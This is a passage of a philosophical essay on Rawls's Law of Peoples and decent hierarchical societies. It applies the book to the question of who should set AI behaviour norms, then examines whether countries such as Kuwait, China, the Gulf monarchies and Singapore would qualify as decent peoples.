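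Macedo's better argument is that liberal countries also differ from one another on matters of basic justice. Britain has a monarch and an established church, Germany bans parties that oppose its constitution, and the United States keeps the death penalty. Switzerland, which he does not discuss, is a closer parallel to a decent people. It did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, yet the Council of Europe had admitted it in 1963, and other democracies treated it as an equal. But Swiss women could publish, organise and campaign, and Rawls's list of human rights does not clearly guarantee any of these freedoms to dissenters in a decent society. The example suggests that liberal governments might reasonably give full standing to a society with unequal political rights if its members were free to campaign against the inequality.

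### What is self-determination worth to each member?

Pogge and Beitz complained that Rawls gives peoples interests of their own, apart from those of their members. In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone replies that a defender of self-determination need not do this, because a group's right to govern itself can rest entirely on what self-government contributes to its members' lives. Rawls's domestic theory does not mention citizens' interest in self-government, but there he imagines a closed society, whose citizens can take its independence for granted. Once there are other societies, citizens have reason to care about their own society's independence. Maffettone cites an exchange with the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs in which Rawls worried that a single European market might threaten national traditions of social policy that give meaning to people's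 lives.

Maffettone gives the example of a liberal people that faces repeated terrorist attacks and restricts speech that indirectly supports the terrorists. Other liberal peoples might weigh free speech against security differently, but he thinks the public that lives with the danger should decide.

He is writing here about liberal peoples, whose citizens can vote out a government that restricts too much. In Kazanistan the value of self-determination depends more on who the member is. It is worth something even to a Christian, who may well prefer her own country's rulers to foreign governors who neither share her language nor owe her representatives an answer. Many colonial subjects wanted independence even though they had no assurance of a vote afterwards. But the Christian gains less from her people's independence than a Muslim, who can hold any office. If the right to self-determination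 rests on members' interests, her interests both support and limit it. Maffettone acknowledges that he has not settled how much weight the interest in self-determination should have, even for liberal citizens.

Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, argues that the value of self-determination also best explains which human rights Rawls includes. Rawls could then justify a short list without appealing to the need to please decent peoples. But his omission of free expression would be harder to defend, because if members cannot speak, meet and publish freely, outsiders can hardly tell whether a people has chosen a policy or only its rulers have.

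### Judging a society without intervening in it

Even a strong right to self-determination doesn't settle whether liberal peoples may officially call a decent people's constitution unjust. Tan thinks they may, and that his opponents confuse judging a society with intervening in it. He holds that judging a government illegitimate is necessary to justify a war against it but never sufficient. The war would also have to be a last resort, with proper authorisation, the right intention, a reasonable chance of success and harms not out of proportion to the wrong. Tan regards these as moral conditions, not just strategic ones.

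Blake, in *Political Liberalism Abroad*, makes the same point with an example. He has a right to walk across the quad to his class, but he may not use violence against someone who blocks his way. He still has the right, even though he may not enforce it that way. Blake therefore proposes two tiers of human rights. Only violations of a small core could justify force, while the full set of liberal rights would guide a liberal state's diplomacy and trade.

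Tan would not expel Kazanistan from the United Nations. He wants all states to be able to meet there, because he thinks the alternative is war. The Society of Peoples from which he would exclude it is a moral status, not an organisation. But liberal governments could use that status to decide who joins a trading bloc, as the European Union does when it requires democratic reforms of countries that want to join. When they criticised Kazanistan at international meetings, they would have to give reasons, answer replies in good faith and accept criticism in return. Tan wants the American death penalty to be a legitimate subject at the United Nations, and he criticises Senator Jesse Helms for dismissing a 1998 report on it as "dead on arrival".

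Some measures Tan allows go well beyond judging. He accepts trade disincentives "under appropriate conditions", and he cites Pogge's suggestion that other countries need not recognise an authoritarian government's right to borrow on world markets or to sell its country's resources. If they treated Kazanistan this way, it could lose loans and export income, and its Christians would suffer along with everyone else. Rawls counts such economic pressure as a sanction. Tan has shown that liberals can condemn a constitution without going to war over it, but each kind of pressure short of war still needs its own justification.

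A stricter view draws on Immanuel Kant, whose plan for a peaceful federation of states inspired Rawls's Society of Peoples. Huw Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, describes how the philosopher Burleigh Wilkins extends Kant's ban on intervention to peaceful interference, on the ground that it manipulates a state's subjects as if they were objects. This objection to economic threats is reasonable, but it does not apply to argument. A foreign official who explains to Kazanistan's judges why Christians should be able to become judges treats them as people who can weigh reasons.

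Respect for self-government therefore supports a position between Rawls and Tan. It gives liberal governments good reason not to punish Kazanistan for its constitution, since Kazanistan's members should decide how to change it. But it does not require those governments to declare the constitution acceptable. They could trade with Kazanistan, keep their treaties with it and still say officially that its religious test is unjust.

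Rawls and Tan would still disagree about what to aim for. Tan thinks a fully just world would contain only liberal states, so liberals would accommodate decent peoples only until they could do better. Rawls includes decent peoples in his ideal, even though he hopes they will become more liberal.

### The charge of imperialism

Because Tan measures every society by liberal rights, his critics suspect him of moral imperialism. He replies that universal principles are not imperialist in themselves. It would be wrong to impose principles that people could reasonably reject, but cosmopolitans appeal to people's reason rather than their fear, and must be willing to revise their own views. He points out that liberals have learned from socialists and feminists, and that some non-liberal countries have reminded them of the importance of individual responsibility.

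By this standard, argument and cultural exchange are acceptable, but trade penalties look doubtful. A government that threatens to block Kazanistan's exports relies on the country's fear of losing money, so the threat would be equally effective if the religious test were perfectly just.

Tan concedes that states have used universal principles to disguise their own interests, citing the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, but he answers that the fault lies with those who misuse the principles. Lord Cromer, who in effect governed Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907, condemned Islam for degrading women, and after he retired he led a league against votes for women in Britain. As Tan's answer implies, Cromer's hypocrisy did not weaken Egyptian women's claim to equality, but it gave Egyptians good reason to distrust British officials who talked about it. So even a liberal government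 that is right about Kazanistan's religious test may be the wrong one to campaign against it.

Blake thinks the central evil of imperialism was its denial that colonised people were the moral equals of their colonisers, so he finds it much less worrying to export a demand for equality. He adds that foreign cultures are as divided as American culture, which includes both the left-wing critic Noam Chomsky and the conservative Pat Buchanan. Kazanistan's reformers are as much a part of its culture as its clergy. This is a good answer to the claim that equal rights are foreign to Kazanistan, but it does not remove the inequality of power between countries. Blake observes that Grenada has reason to worry about American intervention, while the United States has little to fear from Grenada, and the same is true of trade pressure.

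Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, sees a "soft" cultural imperialism in Rawls too, because he hopes that decent peoples will come to prefer liberal institutions, even though he relies on respect and persuasion. She also thinks he undervalues bargaining and compromise, which can keep the peace between peoples who share no principles.

Audard's charge seems overstated in one respect, since hoping that others will change their minds is different from making them do so. But a minister in Kazanistan might well find it condescending that liberals respect his country partly because they expect their respect to make it more liberal. Rawls could avoid this objection by saying only that decent institutions deserve respect, but then he could no longer use the prospect of reform as a reason for accepting the injustice.

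### Does outside pressure lead to reform?

Rawls expects that pressuring decent peoples would cause resentment, while respecting them would encourage reform. Tan agrees that a foreign attack could strengthen a society's conservatives, but he expects peaceful pressure to help its reformers. Researchers cannot directly test either prediction on decent peoples, because Rawls does not claim that any exist, so the available evidence comes from other kinds of country.

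Williams thinks the record of Western democracy promotion favours Rawls. He cites Chris Lazarus, who argued in 2014 that nobody could confidently credit Western efforts with lasting democratisation in the countries they targeted. Lazarus also found a backlash among governments and populations. He blamed the commercial and strategic interests behind these efforts and a narrow focus on elections. Lazarus wanted a more participatory kind of democracy promotion, but Williams would abandon it altogether. He wants Western governments to aim at decency and to build on the institutions and values a society already has, which he thinks might lead to more democracy in the long term.

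The backlash is a serious warning, but part of it followed the Iraq War and attempts to rebuild weak states. Tan does not propose to invade Kazanistan, and its institutions do not need rebuilding.

Research on sanctions is more relevant and less favourable to Rawls. Earlier studies had found that authoritarian countries became less democratic under sanctions. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman used new data to study sanctions that explicitly aim to improve democracy. In the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, they report that such sanctions sometimes fail or backfire, but on average are associated with higher levels of democracy in the target country. This counts against any general claim that pressure makes matters worse, though it does not prove that the sanctions caused the improvement or show how a government that already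 honoured human rights and answered its critics would react.

The European Union, Tan's own example, has a mixed record. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks with former communist countries because of the government's undemocratic conduct. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, lost power after an election the next year, and the country joined in 2004. Hungary joined the same year, but after 2010 its government weakened the courts and the independent press. The prospect of joining seems to have helped reformers in Slovakia, but membership did not keep Hungary liberal. Many Slovaks also wanted to join the Union, whereas Kazanistan may not want anything that liberal peoples could offer it in exchange for reform.

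Switzerland provides some support for Rawls's view that respect and reform go together. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and the country remained in good standing abroad. In the late 1960s its government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with reservations, including one on women's lack of the vote. Women's organisations protested, thousands marched on Bern in 1969, and in 1971 Swiss men approved women's suffrage. No foreign government had threatened sanctions, but the campaigners could point to a European standard that their country did not meet, and they were free to organise around it. Rawls's Law of Peoples contains no standard of equal political rights, so reformers in Kazanistan could argue only from their own society's idea of justice.

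## What would a say for decent peoples over AI norms consist of?

A say for decent peoples over AI norms could mean that Kazanistan decides how AI systems behave within its borders, or that it helps write the rules for AI systems everywhere, on equal terms with Canada.

Rawls proposed neither, and nobody seems to have developed either in detail from *The Law of Peoples*. The nearest precedent is a 2020 paper by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind.

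### Gabriel's proposal

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the main task is to find fair ways to choose principles for AI, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Citing *The Law of Peoples*, he argued that even someone who had found the true theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason. Building it into machines would therefore impose it on people who disagreed.

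Gabriel cites the book again for the idea that non-liberal societies might endorse principles of justice through their own overlapping consensus, in which members support the same principles for different reasons. An AI system would then follow the principles of the society that uses it, as long as those principles "command the right kind of support". Gabriel does not specify what kind of support is right. He says that people in such societies live under principles "that they have themselves endorsed", but this is too generous a description of Kazanistan. A Christian there might accept much of the official idea of the common good and still reject the rule that bars her from becoming a judge.

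Gabriel thinks local principles are not enough, for three reasons. First, some practices are oppressive even if most of a society supports them, and controlling a territory does not entitle a government to decide how AI is used there. Second, societies with defensible principles may come into conflict because their principles differ. Third, he expected that advanced AI might be hard to divide by country, much as the internet kept its basic protocols when governments tried to localise it. This third reason has held up only partly, because developers can now adapt a model to a country with some extra training. But the study ABC News described suggests that one government's restrictions can affect answers elsewhere.

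He therefore looks for principles that people around the world could support, and human rights are his leading candidate. He notes that scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he leaves open which rights AI should follow. Rights against being harmed have wide support, but a designer can't work out from them what an AI system should prioritise. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine.

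Gabriel also considered the ethics codes that companies and governments had published. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed about what these words meant. It also found that few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concluded that talk of a global consensus "may be premature".

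Another of Gabriel's proposals uses the veil of ignorance, asking what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, might want opportunities for human control, and might even insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people most. This is in effect a global original position, although Gabriel does not call it that. In discussing voting, he leaves open whether individuals or states should be represented. The paper therefore includes the starting points of both Rawls and his critics without choosing between them.

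### What later writers take from Rawls

More recent work on AI draws mainly on Rawls's theory of justice within one society. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites only *A Theory of Justice* among Rawls's works. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) compares its approach to political liberalism because both protect the conditions for legitimate disagreement without deciding the outcome. *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether AI systems could have the sense of justice that Rawls expects of citizens. None of these uses of Rawls requires a view about what liberal peoples owe to decent ones.

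*Justice After Identity* (2026) borrows Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their considered judgments until the two fit together. It treats human preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not as the final standard, since a discriminatory policy may be popular and still unjust. On this view, even if a survey showed that most people in Kazanistan wanted a chatbot to defend the religious test for high office, that would not settle whether the chatbot should defend it.

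*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites Rawls's later work, among other sources, for the view that people who disagree about values should be able to see the disagreement. A chatbot that followed this advice in Kazanistan could explain the official case for the religious test, but it would also have to tell users that some people reject it.

Researchers who want AI to reflect many values usually start from individuals. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes one common method, which is to collect preferences from many people and combine them. A Christian in Kazanistan would count as one person among many under that method, whereas a scheme built on *The Law of Peoples* would count her only through the delegate who speaks for her whole people.

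### The parts of a Rawlsian scheme

Most of the parts for such a scheme are in Rawls's book, but each application to AI below extends what he wrote. The parties would represent liberal and decent peoples. Besides the facts Rawls already puts behind the veil, they should not know whether their people has a leading developer, plenty of advanced chips, or a language that is common in training data. Otherwise the American delegate could hold out for rules that suited American companies. Rawls similarly argues that peoples who did not know whether their economies were large or small would agree to fair standards of trade that kept markets competitive (pp. 42–43).

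Companies would have no vote. OpenAI, for example, would have to follow the norms that peoples agreed on, as an exporter follows trade rules. Individuals would not have their own representatives either.

Human rights would set a minimum standard for every AI system. If that standard is the list in Rawls's footnote, a people could not use AI to run forced labour, torture prisoners or persecute a minority. An AI system that advised judges would have to treat similar cases alike. The list includes the Universal Declaration's article on privacy, so it probably rules out much mass surveillance, although Rawls leaves room for interpretation. But the list does not include a right to information, so it would not guarantee anyone a chatbot that answers questions about politics.

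Above this floor, each people could settle local norms for itself. Kazanistan might want its schools' AI tutors to teach Islam as the national religion, or its chatbots to refuse to write jokes about the Prophet. To remain decent, its rulers would have to consult every group about these norms and defend them in public, so a secret list of forbidden topics would be hard to justify. A chatbot that refused to help a Christian write an objection to submit to her representative body would also be a problem, because a decent people must allow dissent.

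| | Local norms | Shared norms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each people, for systems used in its own territory | All liberal and decent peoples, as equals |
| What they decide | How systems treat matters such as religion, manners and politics | Rules for systems used in every society |
| Minimum for every system | Rawls's list of human rights | Rawls's list of human rights |
| What a society must do to qualify | Honour human rights and threaten no one | Be liberal or decent, which includes giving members a role in political decisions |
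| Who does not qualify | Outlaw states | Outlaw states, burdened societies and benevolent absolutisms |

Well-ordered peoples owe burdened societies assistance, which might include help with computing and technical training. But until a burdened society becomes well-ordered, other peoples would write the shared rules for the AI systems it uses.

### Why the two versions need different justifications

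The case for a say over local AI norms rests on self-determination. Kazanistan's members have to live with the AI systems used there, and other governments have reason to respect their independence. This argument depends little on whether the government consults its members. A king who consulted nobody could still set his country's AI norms without facing sanctions, provided he honoured human rights, but other governments would not have to accept him as an equal partner in writing shared norms.

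Kazanistan's right to be left alone allows it to regulate foreign chatbots or build its own, but does not oblige an American company to make one to Kazanistan's specifications. If the American government banned companies from selling Kazanistan such a chatbot in order to make the country more liberal, the ban would be an economic sanction of the kind Rawls rules out. A company's own decision not to sell is different, because Rawls allows private efforts to encourage reform, and refusing to sell seems no worse than those. But only a few companies can build the leading models, so if they all refused, the effect might be much the same as a government ban.

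Self-determination cannot justify a say over shared norms, because those norms also govern people elsewhere. If Kazanistan helped decide what a chatbot may say about religion in Toronto, Canadians could object that this interfered with their own self-determination. Answering them requires Rawls's stronger claim that decent peoples are equal members of the Society of Peoples. Someone could reject that claim, as Tan does, and still let Kazanistan set its own local norms.

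With an equal say, Kazanistan's influence would depend on how peoples make decisions. The parties to an original position must all agree, so each has a veto. Canada would veto a worldwide ban on criticising religion, and Kazanistan would veto a worldwide guarantee that chatbots will criticise any government on request. Each people would then decide these matters for itself. The shared norms would be those that both wanted, such as a ban on helping anyone to make biological weapons. Under majority voting, the larger group, whether liberal or decent peoples, could impose its norms on the other.

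Vetoes work less well where a norm can't vary by country. Suppose a developer trains one model for the whole world, and the way it discusses religion carries over into every local version. If Canada and Kazanistan veto each other's proposals, the model will still discuss religion in some way, and the developer will decide how. The scheme would need a rule for such cases, and Rawls doesn't provide one.

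### Who has a say in international agreements?

United Nations bodies give non-liberal states a more secure place than Rawls does, because they do not require a government to be decent. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI. In it, UNESCO (2021) calls for innovation that anchors AI in human rights and fundamental freedoms. All 193 member states, including China and the United Kingdom, approved it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, had left UNESCO and had no vote.

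States were the parties to this agreement, and liberal and non-liberal states had equal standing. But their agreement may not mean much. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that the text opposes using AI for mass surveillance, that states apply it voluntarily, and that some states that adopted it were known to carry out such surveillance. Rawls wants peoples to accept shared principles sincerely and to follow them, and a unanimous vote for a voluntary text doesn't show that they do either.

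The UN has since created a more regular forum. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested parties. It covers only non-military AI. The resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, but its reports may not prescribe policy.

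The United Nations advertises the Dialogue as the first time every country has a seat at the table on AI. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations took part in the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported emerging agreement on four broad points. One, as summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. A government that rejects free expression could accept this, because the point leaves open which rights count.

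The attendance rules partly resemble a consultation hierarchy. Accredited organisations may take part, but Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that nobody may attend solely as an individual. A dissenter from Kazanistan would therefore need an organisation to speak for her. Unlike at home, she could choose a foreign one, but governments at the Dialogue would have no duty to answer it. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and civil society groups, reports that several organisations had no chance to engage and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

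Governments also keep the final stage for themselves. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will hold consultations between governments, taking other contributions into account, to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Kazanistan would have an equal say in these talks, but the outcome will not bind anyone, so the companies that write AI norms could ignore it.

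The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is closer to what Tan would want. This binding treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law when AI is used. Members of the Council, the European Union and the states that helped to draft the treaty may sign it. Other states can join only if they are invited and every existing party consents. Kazanistan would therefore have no right to join, although the treaty does not exclude every non-liberal government. Azerbaijan may sign as a member of the Council, and the Holy See, which governs Vatican City as a monarchy, may sign because it took part in the drafting.

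### What can a government obtain from a developer?

Governments can also go directly to developers. When OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in 2025, it promised "AI of, by and for the needs of each particular country", but Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear how far the company would customise ChatGPT. OpenAI has since given a partial answer, saying that localisation in the consumer version may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a local law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

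The exception for local law could be very large. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prevents localisation from overriding binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". If Kazanistan failed to persuade OpenAI to suppress criticism of the religious test as offensive to its culture, it might get the same result by outlawing that criticism. Its citizens would at least see a notice, and could ask their representatives why the law exists. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this exception.

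OpenAI's rules for moral questions come close to Rawls's division between human rights and matters that peoples may settle for themselves. The Model Spec tells ChatGPT to present different cultural views on most moral questions without taking sides, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Rawls counts both as violations of human rights. One example in the Model Spec concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions criticism based on human rights. The Model Spec rejects an answer that says modern courts should replace them.

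However, OpenAI's red lines go further than Rawls's list, since the company also promises not to let its models be used to erode participation in civic processes. A government that used ChatGPT to discourage minorities from taking part in politics might violate this rule without violating any right on Rawls's list.

Some consumer protections may not apply to systems that a government runs. OpenAI encourages outside developers and organisations to follow its localisation rules but does not require them to. If the version for the United Arab Emirates counts as an organisation's own system, it could take a political side that the consumer version may not take. A person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Residents could still use the global version, subject to local law.

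OpenAI makes these arrangements with governments. In November 2026, for example, it announced a partnership with Chile, led by its science ministry, to help public officials and local startups use AI. OpenAI's localisation policy does not require a government to consult its own people before asking for changes, so a benevolent absolutism can negotiate on the same terms as a democracy. No government has a vote on the Model Spec itself.

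A government's influence over local norms therefore depends partly on what it can offer. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati company working on the UAE's chatbot, had bought shares in OpenAI, and that Abu Dhabi might be important to OpenAI's next fundraising round. Rawls's veil would hide this kind of advantage from the parties. In actual negotiations, a poor country could well obtain less than a rich monarchy, even if it consulted all its members and the monarchy consulted none.

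## Would any existing government qualify?

Actual governments negotiate over AI, so anyone applying *The Law of Peoples* to those negotiations has to decide which governments are decent. Rawls names none. He thinks a government like Kazanistan's would be viable if its rulers did not favour the rich or come to enjoy power for its own sake (p. 75), and he calls something like Kazanistan the best we can realistically hope for (p. 78). He adds that, by very high standards, no reasonably just democracy exists either (p. 75).

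Rawls concedes that the case for liberal democracy would succeed if history showed that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive (p. 79). But he then assumes that decent peoples exist "or could exist", a much easier condition to meet, because a society can be possible even if nearly every attempt at it fails. A liberal government could accept that a country like Kazanistan is possible and still see no point in reserving a seat for one on an AI body if no such country ever applied.

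Nili defends the coherence of Rawls's theory but thinks the main problem with equal respect for decent hierarchies is empirical, not normative. *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West* argues that Rawls built Kazanistan out of Islamic values rather than idealising any actual Islamic people. The Ottoman precedent that Rawls cites supports only Kazanistan's religious policy, not its consultation hierarchy.

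### The countries that scholars have named

Tan wrote in 2005 that no real country would qualify, because Rawls's categories are ideal types, but he listed as illustrations some countries whose constitutions came close: Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia.

The fullest attempt to test real states is Förster's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*. Using data from 2000 to 2009, she looked for "aspiring decent" societies, which broadly meet Rawls's criteria but sometimes fall short. She first removed democracies, then states that failed to secure one or more of Rawls's four human rights, then states without five years of stable government. She then checked how the nine remaining states let their people take part in politics, through elections, parties, representative bodies or direct access to the ruler. Only Oman, Qatar and Singapore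 passed, and Oman did so "with deficits".

Förster rejected Kuwait because of recurring reports of abuse in detention and because the government seldom published the results of its investigations. The political scientist Michael Doyle had considered Kuwait a suitable candidate in 2006, along with Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The two scholars applied the same book to the same region within a few years of each other and disagreed about several countries.

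The table gives current scores from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100 each year.

| Country | Who named it | Score in 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Tan | 53 | Partly free |
| Singapore | Tan, Förster | 48 | Partly free |
| Tunisia | Tan | 42 | Partly free |
| Jordan | Tan | 34 | Partly free |
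| Kuwait | Tan | 30 | Not free |
| Qatar | Förster | 25 | Not free |
| Oman | Förster | 24 | Not free |
| Saudi Arabia | Tan ("possibly") | 9 | Not free |

These totals do not measure decency, because forty of the points are for political rights, and Kazanistan would lose many of those for having unelected rulers, which Rawls permits. Recent events are more informative, and several count against the governments on the list.

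Kuwait was a plausible example of a decent hierarchical people in 2005 because it had an elected parliament that often challenged the government. The emir dissolved that parliament in 2024. According to Freedom House's *Kuwait*, an appeal court ruled in 2025 on seven former members and candidates convicted over their opposition to the dissolution, and five received prison terms of two to four years. The government has also stripped more than 50,000 people of citizenship since 2024, leaving many of them stateless. In June 2025 the police detained Mohammed al-Barghash, an activist for Kuwait's stateless population, after he publicly asked to meet the interior minister about their situation, which is the kind of request Rawls requires a decent government to answer.

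But in 2025 the same government promoted women to senior prosecutorial posts for the first time, which some Islamist members of the elected parliament had opposed. Consultation does not always lead to equal treatment, and an absolute ruler may sometimes treat women better than a representative body would.

Tunisia's president has likewise concentrated power, and Freedom House's *Regional Trends* reports that his administration now tries civilian critics in military courts. Qatar elected most of its advisory council for the first time in 2021, then abolished those elections by referendum in 2024. Bhutan, another of Doyle's possible candidates, has instead become a parliamentary democracy and now scores 69. Its monarchy led that change, which fits Rawls's hope that a hierarchical society may come to see the advantages of liberal institutions.

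The current record comes close to supporting the claim that hierarchical regimes "nearly always" oppress. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Förster found only three aspiring decent societies worldwide, and one of them has since abolished its national elections. Rawls's defenders can answer that most autocracies never tried to consult their members, so their record is weak evidence about societies that do. That is a fair point, but too few governments have combined serious consultation with unelected rule for the evidence to give much support to either side.

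### China

China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore all influence AI norms through their models, money or regulations. Freedom House scores countries from 0 to 4 on separate questions, and some of those questions roughly match the human rights that Rawls lists.

| Freedom House question | Closest right on Rawls's list | China | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
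| Protection from illegitimate force | Life and security | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Free practice of religion | Liberty of conscience | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Freedom from economic exploitation | Freedom from forced labour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Property and private business | Personal property | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal treatment in law and practice | Formal equality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The match is loose. Equal treatment, for example, covers discrimination that Rawls's formal equality might permit.

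The first criterion of decency is that a society has no aggressive aims. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises force against Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so whether this counts as an aggressive aim depends partly on whether the Taiwanese are a separate people, which Rawls gives no test for deciding.

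China clearly fails the human rights criterion. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) says the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, have interned more than one million Uyghurs and members of other Turkic minorities. It also reports forced labour, coerced sterilisation and confessions obtained through torture. Many of the internment centres had reportedly closed by 2020, but Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) says that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned. The Chinese government describes the centres as voluntary schools that curbed extremism, but leaked internal documents describe armed guards with orders to shoot anyone trying to escape.

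A society must meet all of Rawls's criteria, so a government that imprisons a minority does not qualify, even if it greatly reduces poverty. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty since 1980. That is a great achievement, and it is relevant to Rawls's criteria because his right to life includes subsistence, but it does not make up for failing the others.

China has institutions that look like a consultation hierarchy. Eight small non-communist parties sit in an official advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, and minorities have representatives in the national legislature. But Freedom House reports that the eight parties must accept the Communist Party's leadership to exist, that the minority representatives are largely symbolic, and that women may not campaign for their interests outside party structures. The constitution gives people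 a right to petition the government, but officials often intercept petitioners on their way to government offices and send them home or detain them.

The courts also fall short as a place for officials to defend the law in public. Party committees influence verdicts, and courts routinely try activists in secret. Even a judge who sincerely believed that the law serves everyone would fail Rawls's test, given the abuses in Xinjiang.

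On Rawls's classification, China is an outlaw state rather than a benevolent absolutism because it violates the human rights of a minority as a matter of policy. It would not take part when peoples wrote shared AI norms, although its companies build some of the most widely used models.

### The Gulf monarchies

Of the countries considered here, Saudi Arabia most resembles Kazanistan on paper. Islam is the state religion, and the king appoints a Consultative Council to advise him. The country has no elected national legislature, according to State Media Monitor's *Saudi Arabia*, but Rawls does not require one.

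Saudi Arabia differs from Kazanistan in its treatment of religion and dissent. Kazanistan lets minorities practise their faith without fear, whereas Saudi Arabia does not allow churches and scores 0 for religious freedom. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* counts at least 356 executions in 2025, up from 170 in 2023. Many of those executed were foreigners convicted of nonlethal drug offences, and at least two had been convicted over protests that took place when they were minors. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Saudi Arabia* (2026) says the execution of the journalist Turki al-Jasser in June 2025 raised concerns that the government uses the death penalty against peaceful dissent.

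Rules published in February 2025 nevertheless gave Saudi women more say over the transfer of male guardianship and strengthened their rights in divorce, though the guardianship system remains. Rawls imagines that women in Kazanistan won reforms because officials listened to dissent. Saudi Arabia gave women the right to drive in 2018, but just weeks earlier its police had arrested several women for campaigning for it.

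The United Arab Emirates is a better candidate for a benevolent absolutism. It permits churches and temples and scores 2 for religious freedom. Its foreign policy is disputed. It joined the Saudi-led war in Yemen in 2015 at the request of Yemen's recognised government, and denies accusations that it has armed a militia in Sudan's civil war.

Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) says the country holds limited elections for a federal advisory body, but all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. This alone would not disqualify it, since Kazanistan's representative bodies are also advisory and its rulers also make the decisions. The problem is that Rawls also requires every group to have a body that represents it, and officials to answer dissent. Non-citizens are an overwhelming majority of the country's residents and cannot vote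 for the advisory body. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that in 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial that the organisation considers unfair.

If the rulers released all 53 and secured every right on Rawls's list, but still consulted only the people they chose, the country would be a benevolent absolutism. It could set local norms for the chatbots its residents use, but it would have no say in the norms that peoples agree to share, because a government that does not listen to its members cannot credibly say what they would accept. At present the country may not even be a benevolent absolutism, since Rawls counts the Universal Declaration's articles on arbitrary arrest and fair trials among human rights proper.

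### Singapore

Singapore has the strongest claim. It has fought no wars, and it protects property and most religious practice. In May 2025 the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, won 87 of the 97 seats in parliament, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Singapore* (2026). Opposition parties compete, but Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) says the legal framework constrains their growth.

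Singapore is not a hierarchical society of the kind Rawls describes, because every adult citizen has a vote. But it does represent groups as well as individuals. In many constituencies, parties must nominate teams that include a member of an ethnic minority, and in 2017 only Malay candidates could stand for president. Rawls allows for decent peoples without a consultation hierarchy, and Singapore could be one of them.

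Singapore has faults even by Rawls's standard. The government has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses since 1972 and detains members who refuse military service, which conflicts with his rule that a decent society persecutes no religion. It can also hold suspects without trial under its Internal Security Act. Its use of the death penalty for drug offences has drawn international criticism, but if executing people were enough to disqualify a country from the Society of Peoples, the United States and Japan would be disqualified too.

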